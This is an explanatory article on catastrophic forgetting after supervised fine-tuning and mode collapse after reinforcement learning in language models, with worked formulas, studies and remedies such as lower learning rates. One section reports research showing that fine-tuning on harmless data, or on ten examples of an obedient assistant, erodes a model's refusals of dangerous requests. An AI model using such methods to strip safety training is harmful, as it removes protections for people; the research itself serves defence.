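# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuning and mode collapse in reinforcement learning: causes, symptoms and remedies

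## Two ways to train a language model further, and how each can fail

Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse are two kinds of damage that further training can do to a language model. In catastrophic forgetting, a model trained on new material loses much of its earlier ability on tasks outside that material. In mode collapse, a model that could once give many good replies to a prompt gives the same few over and over. Engineers usually associate forgetting with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and collapse with reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own answers according to a score. But researchers have observed each failure under both kinds of training.

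### From continuing text to answering questions

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one token according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it π, so that π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x.

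Pretraining comes first and takes most of the work. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, start at random values. Training adjusts them to make the token that actually comes next in a vast collection of text more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at replying to people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention John McCain, a law on internet gambling and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 by training it further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

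Further training takes two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model prompts with answers written by people or other models, and raises the probability of those answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies only the prompts. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The score, or reward, may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or code runs.

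Most current models go through both, often more than once. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 was trained on about a million example answers, then on about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and then with RL on some 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a first round of SFT, a long run of RL, a second round of SFT on roughly 800,000 examples, and more RL. The term "base model" can therefore be ambiguous. Many engineers use it only for a model fresh from pretraining, but for measuring damage, the useful base model is the model just before the training run under discussion, whatever its earlier training.

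### The two losses

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For SFT the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the example answers, averaged over the examples:

L(SFT) = −E[ log π(y | x) ], with y taken from the example answers

Here E stands for the average and log for the natural logarithm. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of an example answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The whole answer then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the loss is 1.61. If training raises the answer's probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Pretraining uses the same formula, but in SFT engineers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

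The usual RL methods for language models are policy-gradient methods, and their loss looks almost the same:

L(RL) = −E[ A(x, y) log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from π itself

The new factor A, called the advantage, measures how much better this answer scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two formulas and points out two differences.

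One difference is where the answers come from. SFT takes them from a fixed collection, which may include answers unlike anything the model would ever have written. If the model gives an example answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, SFT still trains the model on it, and the loss is large (9.21). RL can reinforce only what the model produces, and in 64 attempts at the prompt, the chance of producing this answer at least once is about 0.6%. Training outputs sampled from the current model are on-policy data, and all others are off-policy. Lambert notes that people who tune models on preferences use the term more loosely, also applying "on-policy" to answers that the same model wrote before the tuning began.

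The other difference is that RL directly lowers the probability of answers that score below the average, because they have a negative advantage. SFT lowers the probability of answers outside its training data only as a side effect of raising the probability of those in it, since the probabilities must add up to one.

A method can have one of these two properties without the other. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) describes several methods as variants of one update rule that differ in where the answers come from and how much weight each answer receives. In SFT every example has a weight of 1. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning the model writes answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model is trained on the rest with ordinary SFT. If fresh answers are sampled as the model changes, this method is on-policy like RL, but it never trains the model against wrong answers. Direct preference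 optimisation has the opposite combination. It uses pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Comparisons of SFT with RL therefore change both properties at once unless they are designed to separate them.

The same paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common RL algorithm. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments, and the algorithm scores each one against its group:

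A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of four answers to a chemistry question is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. If all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. If one answer in 64 is right, its advantage is +7.94. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a lot of weight, and Lambert reports a dispute over whether this helps or distorts training.

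GRPO then maximises, on average over the group,

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where ρ is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping is a brake. With ε at 0.2, a good answer stops gaining from a batch of samples once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a bad one stops losing once its probability has fallen by a fifth. The last term is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference model. Its strength β was 0.04 in the original experiments. Many later projects have turned it off.

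In both SFT and RL, the loss determines which way each weight moves, and the learning rate determines how far. In the simplest scheme, the new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate times the slope of the loss. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is 2, one step takes the weight to 0.4994 at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and to 0.49998 at 1 × 10⁻⁵. Practical optimisers rescale the slope first, but the learning rate still multiplies the result. Lambert cites these two rates for the pretraining and the SFT of the open model OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues used a still lower rate for RL, 1 × 10⁻⁶. Step sizes are hard to compare across models and algorithms, though, and OLMo 2's successor used an SFT rate five to eight times higher.

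### Five jokes and a chemistry test

A hypothetical model can illustrate the difference between the two failures. When asked for a joke, it tells one of five equally good jokes, each 20% of the time. It also answers 80% of the questions on a chemistry test correctly.

Suppose a company trains the model by RL to be funnier, and it then tells one of the five jokes 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. This is mode collapse, and the model still answers chemistry questions as well as before. Suppose the company instead fine-tunes the original model on legal contracts. The model becomes good at contracts and still tells all five jokes, but because of catastrophic forgetting it now gets only 45% of the chemistry questions right.

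| | Share of each joke | Entropy of the jokes | Chemistry accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.61 nats | 80% |
| After mode collapse | 96%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.22 nats | 80% |
| After catastrophic forgetting | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.61 nats | 45% |

The two failures need different tests, because the collapsed model would still pass a chemistry test and the forgetful model would still tell a variety of jokes. Detecting collapse takes repeated requests, since the collapsed model's favourite joke is as good as it ever was. Ten requests produce four or five different jokes on average from the base model, and between one and two from the collapsed model. The natural measures of forgetting are the gain in accuracy on the new task and the drop in average accuracy on other tasks. If chemistry stands for all the other tasks here, the drop is 35 percentage points.

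Entropy, in the table's third column, measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over all possible outputs, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Five jokes at 20% each have an entropy of log 5, or 1.61 nats. After the collapse, the favourite contributes 0.04 and the other four contribute 0.18 in total, so the entropy falls to 0.22. A model that always told the same joke would have an entropy of zero. A loss of entropy can also be an improvement, as when a policy moves from 80% to 100% on the answer to a question with only one right answer.

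Entropy describes one distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence describes how far one distribution, P, is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log (P / Q)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical, and it depends on their order. The forward KL averages over samples from the fixed distribution, here the base model's. Its value from the base model to the collapsed policy is 0.2 log(0.2/0.96) + 4 × 0.2 log(0.2/0.01), or 2.08 nats. The reverse KL averages over samples from the policy in training, and its value is 0.96 log(0.96/0.2) + 4 × 0.01 log(0.01/0.2), or 1.39 nats.

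The gap comes from the four neglected jokes. Together they make up 80% of the base model's output, so they dominate the forward KL, but they have little effect on the reverse KL because they make up only 4% of the collapsed policy's output. If the policy dropped them, the forward KL would be infinite, while the reverse KL would rise only to 1.61.

Each kind of training minimises KL in one of the two directions. As Lambert shows, the SFT loss equals the forward KL from the distribution of the example answers to the policy, plus the entropy of the examples, which training cannot change. If the examples contained the five jokes in equal numbers, the collapsed policy would have an SFT loss of 3.69, made up of 2.08 from the forward KL and 1.61 from the entropy. SFT on such data would therefore penalise the collapse heavily. RL with a KL penalty amounts to minimising the reverse KL, from the policy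 to a target distribution that combines the reference model with the reward.

All these joke figures are for a single prompt. The model has a separate distribution over answers for every question, so entropy and KL on requests for jokes don't directly measure its behavior on chemistry questions.

### Where the names come from

The older term, catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference, comes from psychologists who used small neural networks to model human memory. French (1999) writes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that two papers generally get the credit for revealing the problem. In the first, from 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 additions involving the number one until it got them all right, then on 17 involving the number two. The share of the earlier sums it could still do fell to 1%, then to zero by the fifteenth round of the new training.

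McCloskey and Cohen also used a network to repeat a 1959 experiment in which people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cues. People still remembered half of the first list after an amount of practice on the second that left the network remembering almost none of it. When they mixed the two lists in training, the network learned both. The second paper, Ratcliff's *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990), reported that other networks rapidly lost even well-learned material as they learned new material.

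Language models also forget less when they are trained on old and new material together than when they are trained on one after the other. Shao and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on code, and it then solved 40.0% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. After further training on mathematics, it solved only 17.0%. A model trained on code and mathematics together solved 39.4%.

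The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) warned that the generator might turn too many different random inputs into the same picture, and called this "the Helvetica scenario". A mode is a peak of a distribution, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the name refers to a generator that reproduces only some of the peaks in the real data. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, the pictures may share a colour scheme, for example, or show several views of the same dog.

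Language-model researchers borrowed the term "mode collapse" and use it more loosely. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it for the loss of diversity in a model's samples after RL. They add that some narrowing is welcome. If a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, it does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times and "no" once. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, found that the stories written by OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo were more generic and repetitive than those written by the company's older models. Hamilton believed that nobody had yet reported mode collapse in large language models, but the 2023 survey contradicts this.

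Real jokes showed a pattern like that of the invented ones in *Persona Generators* (2026), a study of how to make models imitate a wide range of people. Jokes written with standard prompting methods clustered around skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership. *Persona Generators* calls this severe mode collapse, but the clustering shows only that the jokes were narrow. To attribute this to a particular training run, we would need to know how varied the model's jokes were before it.

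A third term, "model collapse", sounds like "mode collapse" but means something else. It arises when people train a new model on data that an earlier model generated, then train another on the new model's output, and so on. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) analyses this process mathematically and finds that each generation inherits the bias of the one before and adds to it. Model collapse involves machine-made data and a succession of models, whereas forgetting and mode collapse can each happen to one model in one training run, even if people wrote every example. The literature does not always keep mode collapse and model collapse separate. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of repetitive machine-written stories, dates mode collapse in language models to the arrival of SFT and RLHF, then in the next sentence links fears about it to the growing amount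 of synthetic text in training data.

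## How narrow supervised fine-tuning damages earlier abilities

When a company fine-tunes a model on legal contracts, the SFT loss depends only on how probable the model makes those contracts. It has no term for chemistry, jokes or anything else the model could do before. Training therefore makes changes to the weights that raise the probability of the contracts, even if they ruin the model's ability to do chemistry.

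Fine-tuning a model only on contracts is likely to affect its answers about chemistry because the model uses the same weights for both subjects. Each step moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on contracts, and nothing in the procedure measures the effect on chemistry. Pretraining avoids this problem by mixing subjects. If one step hurts chemistry, later steps on chemistry text repair the damage. Narrow fine-tuning lacks those later steps because its data contains no chemistry.

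### Why the same step can do little harm or a lot

The damage from a step depends on how sensitive the old abilities are to it. Write θ for the weights, Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L(old) for the loss on the earlier material. For small changes,

L(old)(θ + Δ) ≈ L(old)(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the slope of the old loss and H, the Hessian, is a table of its second derivatives, which give its curvature in every direction. If pretraining ended at a minimum of the old loss, the slope there is zero and the middle term vanishes. For a step along a single direction with curvature h, the old loss therefore rises by ½hΔ².

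A step of 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 10 × 0.01, or 0.05, where the curvature is 10. Where the curvature is 0.01, the same step raises it by ½ × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.00005, a thousand times less. Because the loss is a negative log probability, the first increase makes the old answers about 5% less probable on average, while the second has almost no effect. The increase is proportional to the square of the step length, so doubling the step quadruples it.

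A model with billions of weights can change in billions of directions, most of them much flatter than others. Fine-tuning can teach it a lot with little forgetting if the new task needs movement along flat directions, but even a short run damages earlier abilities if the task needs movement along steep ones. The formula is only an approximation, since real pretraining stops before it reaches an exact minimum and long fine-tuning runs take the weights beyond the range of small changes. Forgetting may also have causes other than curvature. The model may lack the capacity to hold both old and new material, and training on answers unlike its own may force larger changes. Still, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, found a direct link between the flatness of the loss around a language model and how much the model forgot.

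### Why longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

In 2025 Springer and colleagues reported that a better pretrained model can be a worse starting point for fine-tuning. Of two copies saved during the same pretraining run, the later one could score higher on general tasks before SFT and lower after it. They called this catastrophic overtraining. They suspected that longer pretraining leaves a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, but could not say why.

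Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied the learning rate as a possible cause of this damage. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant, using a range of learning rates, and tested them on six general tasks during training. They compared the models at the same SFT loss rather than after the same number of steps, because a model with a higher learning rate learns more per step, and faster learning could be mistaken for greater damage. All the models had lost some general ability, and those trained with higher learning rates had lost more.

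To find out why, the team measured how far individual training steps rotated the model's internal representations away from the base model's, and how much they lowered the SFT loss. The rotation grew in proportion to the length of the step, but longer steps gave diminishing returns in lowering the loss.

Suppose the loss on the new task has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10 along the direction of travel. A step of 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.05 − 0.0125 = 0.0375, and a step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The longer step causes twice the drift for a third more progress. If the curvature doubles to 20, the short step lowers the loss by only 0.025, so it causes as much drift per unit of progress as the long step did at the original curvature. An ordinary learning rate should therefore harm a model in a sharply curved region as a high one harms a model in a flatter region. Rofin and colleagues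 saw this pattern when they held the learning rate fixed and fine-tuned successively later copies of the same model.

Later copies may sit in sharper regions because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Sharpness here means the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh at every step. If h is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with each step, so training can settle only where the sharpness is below about 2/η. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises this limit tenfold. No one has proved that large language models, with their more complicated optimisers, obey the same limit.

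Rofin and colleagues checked the prediction on five models whose developers had published copies from throughout pretraining. Measuring a large model's true sharpness requires too much computation, so they added random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. By this measure, sharpness rose as the learning rate fell. The clearest cases were Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat until the rate came down, then rose sharply. When the team fine-tuned successive copies of SmolLM3 for a fixed number of steps, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining.

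This makes the late cut in the learning rate a better explanation of overtraining than the number of tokens. The match in timing is strong evidence, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish cause. They worked mostly with models of one to three billion weights, and they compared models with the same training loss, which does not show how well each one handled new conversations.

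### How much models lose in practice

Early measurements suggested that forgetting was severe. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models of one to seven billion weights on five writing tasks in sequence, from simplifying text to composing headlines, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. LLaMA-7B's score fell from 37.3% before the training to 24.1% after it, and BLOOMZ-7.1B's fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. Each question has four options, so LLaMA-7B ended up no better than guessing and BLOOMZ-7.1B hardly better.

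Larger models seemed to forget more, possibly because they started with higher scores. The 7.1-billion-weight BLOOMZ lost 7.5 points, while the 1.1-billion-weight version lost 3.4. But the smaller model had started at 27.2%, barely above chance, so its score had little room to fall. Luo and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

Training a model on five unrelated tasks in a row is also harsh, and few developers would do it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage in models that developers had released. It compared almost 30 models with the versions that preceded them, on 12 public benchmarks, and tracked each question separately because averages can hide losses. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others.

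Some of those ten losses are questions the model had only guessed correctly the first time. On four-option questions, a model that guesses gets one right for every three it gets wrong, so with 30 wrong answers, about 10 of the 70 right ones were probably lucky. With an error rate of 30% the second time, three of those 10 would become errors by chance. Harmon and colleagues subtract these, which leaves seven forgotten questions. Their results for seven of the models, in percentage points, were as follows.

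| Model and training | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instruction tuning | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, general instruction tuning | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| LIMO 32B, a small set of reasoning examples | 74.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| OpenThinker2 32B, a broad reasoning set | 74.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| OpenThinker3 7B, a broad reasoning set | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B, code | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
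| OpenMath2 8B, mathematics | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests of all kinds, caused 6.7 to 13.0 points of forgetting, and gains elsewhere roughly made up for it. Narrow training did much more harm. OpenMath2 lost over half of its earlier knowledge. Nemotron Code Reasoning, which was trained on code, forgot twice as much as OpenThinker3, although both started from a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights. But these models differ in many ways besides the breadth of their data, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for heavy reasoning training. Differences of about a point may be noise, because INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model that the researchers suspect hardly changed in training, still appeared to forget 1.3 points and gain 1.4.

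Larger models mostly forgot less, whereas Luo and colleagues saw the opposite trend in weaker models. Forgetting also varied by subject. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B forgot 25.3 points in Harmon and colleagues' culture category and 5.9 in science and technology. That culture category consists of just two tests, one on sports and one on recommending films, so the result is weak evidence about culture in general.

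Harmon and colleagues read the individual answers and found that some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the required form. Models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs. When the options were numbers, other models replied with a number instead of the required letter. The scoring program marked such answers wrong even when the model had retained the fact.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

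Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models lose this behaviour unusually easily. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary public datasets of questions and helpful answers. For Llama, they used the recommended settings and a single pass through the data. They gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5.

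After training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Two other datasets had similar effects. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, which fits the curvature account, but more passes through the data did not always increase it. The models kept their ordinary abilities. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that practice at being helpful may work directly against refusing. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, since a dataset in which every request receives a helpful answer would produce both effects.

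Later work found the same weakness with narrower data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, reports that Llama-2 and Mistral models with seven billion parameters complied with more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, the sentiment of sentences, or code. Arithmetic problems hardly teach a model to comply with dangerous requests, so a conflict between helpfulness and refusal cannot easily explain that result. The format of the examples may also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites research that traced the most damage to examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting.

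Researchers still disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible causes, among them that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, that it depends on a small fraction of the weights, and that the far larger volume of pretraining pulls the model back to its earlier behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain it in terms of curvature, using Fisher information, a closely related measure of how strongly a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. For refusals, this sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. After only 100 harmless examples, it had risen again in the parts of the network nearest the output, and refusals could collapse while general ability declined only mildly.

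Guo and colleagues also note that a few safety examples can restore the refusals. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests internally and has lost only the link between recognising them and refusing them.

### Whether the knowledge is gone or only out of reach

A test score cannot show whether forgotten knowledge has left the weights. The hypothetical model from the previous section answered 80% of chemistry questions correctly before it learned to write contracts and 45% afterwards. It might have lost the chemistry, or it might now treat 44% of the questions as requests to draft a contract and answer the rest as accurately as before, which would also give a score of about 45%.

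Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, favour the second kind of explanation. In Harmon and colleagues' summary, they argue that fine-tuning skews the model's inference about which task a prompt calls for but leaves the ability itself in place, so a different prompt can bring it back. If a prompt restores the ability without giving away the answers, that is strong evidence that the ability was still in the weights, because prompting doesn't change them. Failing to find such a prompt is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone, since a better prompt may exist.

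Brief retraining is a more powerful way to look for hidden knowledge, but it may teach the model the missing material again. An experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) rules this out. It used 200,000 invented people with random birthdays, employers and other details. A model first read descriptions of 100,000 of them and learned to answer questions about them, then trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

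At each stage the team took a copy of the model, retrained it briefly on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The people were invented, so learning one person's birthday could not help the model guess another's, and a model that had lost the facts about the second half would have scored close to zero. The copies scored nearly 100% during the collapse and 96% at the end of the new training. The model had kept almost all of the facts but had lost the ability to produce them on request, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

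They report a similar recovery for refusals. Ten training examples that turned Llama-2-7B-Chat into an absolutely obedient assistant cut its safety score from 100% to zero, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. Ten examples seem unlikely to teach a model afresh which requests are dangerous. But the score counts only refusals of harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also do well. To show that the old judgement had survived, the test would also have to check that the model answers harmless requests.

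Other recoveries are even harder to interpret. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight varied tasks in sequence, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and rebounded during training on a later one. The later task may have restored access to a skill the model still had, or partly retaught it. The same doubt applies when an added network repairs the model, as in *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), because the repair system learns from labelled examples of the general tasks.

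In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) recovered old facts without any old examples. They also trained a model on invented people, but split the possible hometowns and employers into two halves. Group A's came from the first half and group B's from the second. They then trained the model on new people whose hometowns and employers all came from the second half. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

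The collapse came from a change that affected all the old facts in the same way. Questions about people's hometowns produce similar internal representations, whoever the person is. At first, the quickest way to lower the loss on the new facts is to push all of these representations towards the second half of the cities. Suppose the model gives an old person's true hometown, Boston, a score of 8, other cities in the first half a score of 3, and cities in the second half a score of 2. A push that adds 10 to every city in the second half raises their scores to 12, so the model names one of them instead. Boston is still five points ahead of the other cities in the first half, so undoing the push would restore the right answer.

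Later training partly reverses the collapse. The network rescales each internal representation to a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves little room for the part that identifies the individual. The model needs that part to learn which city belongs to which new person, and as it learns this, training shrinks the shared shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

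They then tested real facts that a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, could already recall. Training on invented people again made recall of the old facts collapse and then recover. Training on real products and their manufacturers caused a collapse with no recovery, perhaps because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common push stays useful. In both cases, the team took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed its single largest direction. This restored most of the forgotten facts, while removing a random direction of the same size restored none. The edit adds no information about the old facts, so they must have been present in the rest of the weights. It also lowers recall of the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were compared at equal accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled more of the old ones.

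The same experiments show that some knowledge disappears. Each new fact also shifts individual old facts in its own direction. These shifts accumulate, and removing the shared change does not reverse them. When the new people's answers came from both halves of the list, the shared change largely cancelled out, and Palit and colleagues saw a slow, steady loss with no collapse and no recovery. Higher learning rates also deepened the reversible collapse, so some of the extra forgetting that Rofin and colleagues measured at high rates may involve knowledge that the model still holds.

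## Preventing forgetting with learning rate, mixed data and restricted updates

To limit forgetting, engineers can take smaller training steps, train on old data alongside the new, restrict how the weights may change, or repair the model afterwards. Each remedy has a drawback, such as slower training, a weaker result on the new task, or a need for data that the engineer does not have.

### Smaller steps

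Lowering the learning rate is the easiest remedy to try, since it means changing one number. It helps partly because it reduces the effect of noise in training. Each step uses a small batch of examples, so it combines movement useful for the new task with random movement specific to that batch. Suppose an engineer cuts the learning rate to a fifth and takes five times as many steps. The useful movements point roughly the same way, so they add up to the same distance as before. The random ones partly cancel, so their typical total shrinks by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Damage grows with the square of the movement, so the damage from random movement falls fivefold, while the damage from useful movement stays the same.

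In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how a lower learning rate affects performance on the new task. They picked two tasks that open models do badly. In MedCalc, a model reads a patient note and works out a clinical score. In ESCI, it judges how well a product matches a shopper's search. They measured general ability by the average score on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming. The MedCalc results for three models, in per cent, were as follows.

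| Model | MedCalc at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | General at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General at 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.8 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.1 | 55.9 | 26.6 | 67.3 |

On average, the lower learning rate reduced MedCalc scores by 2.4 points but kept general ability scores 31 points higher. Lin and colleagues point out that many earlier reports of severe forgetting came from experiments at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

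They also derived a limit on the damage. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, the old loss rises by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²s

where s measures the size of each step, and the constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so a low learning rate cannot guarantee that the model forgets nothing.

Both constants depend heavily on hard tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability. Most tokens in MedCalc's worked answers were easy for the models, and the exceptions tended to be specialist details such as a conversion factor between drugs. ESCI answers with only a label contain fewer hard tokens than answers with reasoning. In training on label-only answers, the higher learning rate did about as well as the lower one.

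This led Lin and colleagues to propose token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the model's current probability for the token and τ is the median token loss in the batch. If τ is 1, a token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight in the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 1%. At the higher learning rate, TALR raised average general ability from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.7 points. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate still scored much higher on the general tests, at 69.2%.

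However, a lower learning rate does not always reduce forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples for a single pass. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5% at 1 × 10⁻⁵. The slower run also scored lower on competition mathematics (28.7% against 44.3%), so it may have needed more training. But a second pass raised its mathematics score to 39.0% and its instruction score only to 41.6%. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Lin and colleagues, who recommend a rate at most a tenth of either one tested here.

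### A learning rate that follows the loss

With a low constant learning rate, the model can also fail to learn the new task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy on questions about these people from 53.5% to 83.5%, but scores on four general tests dropped by 9.6 points on average. A small constant learning rate cut the drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the questions reached only 65.8%. TALR reached 62.5%. It gives less weight to hard tokens, which here include the names and dates the model has to learn.

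Prashant and colleagues instead vary the learning rate during training. SFT pushes harder on the weights when the model's predictions are worse. They prove that, under some standard assumptions about the network, one step raises the old loss by at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. With small steps the first term dominates. A constant learning rate therefore carries the most risk at the beginning, when the loss is high. Their schedule, FINCH, keeps η√L roughly constant by setting

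η = min( η_base / √(L̄ + ε), η_max )

where L̄ is a running average of recent losses, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and η_max is a cap of 5 × 10⁻⁵. When the average loss is 4, the learning rate is half of η_base. When the loss has fallen to 0.25, the rate is twice η_base, unless the cap applies. Hard tokens keep their full weight within each batch.

With this schedule, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% on the invented authors, and its average on the general tests rose by 0.1 points. The team also tried two other tasks, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician, and repeated all three with Llama-3-8B. Over the six combinations, the average changes on the general tests added up to −61.9 points for ordinary SFT and −3.9 for FINCH, a 93% reduction. Gains on one test can offset losses on another in this total. After learning about the authors, for example, Llama-3-8B lost 4.2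 points on a test of common sense and gained 2.2 on another test. FINCH also made Qwen3-4B's stated confidence less accurate, though by less than ordinary SFT did.

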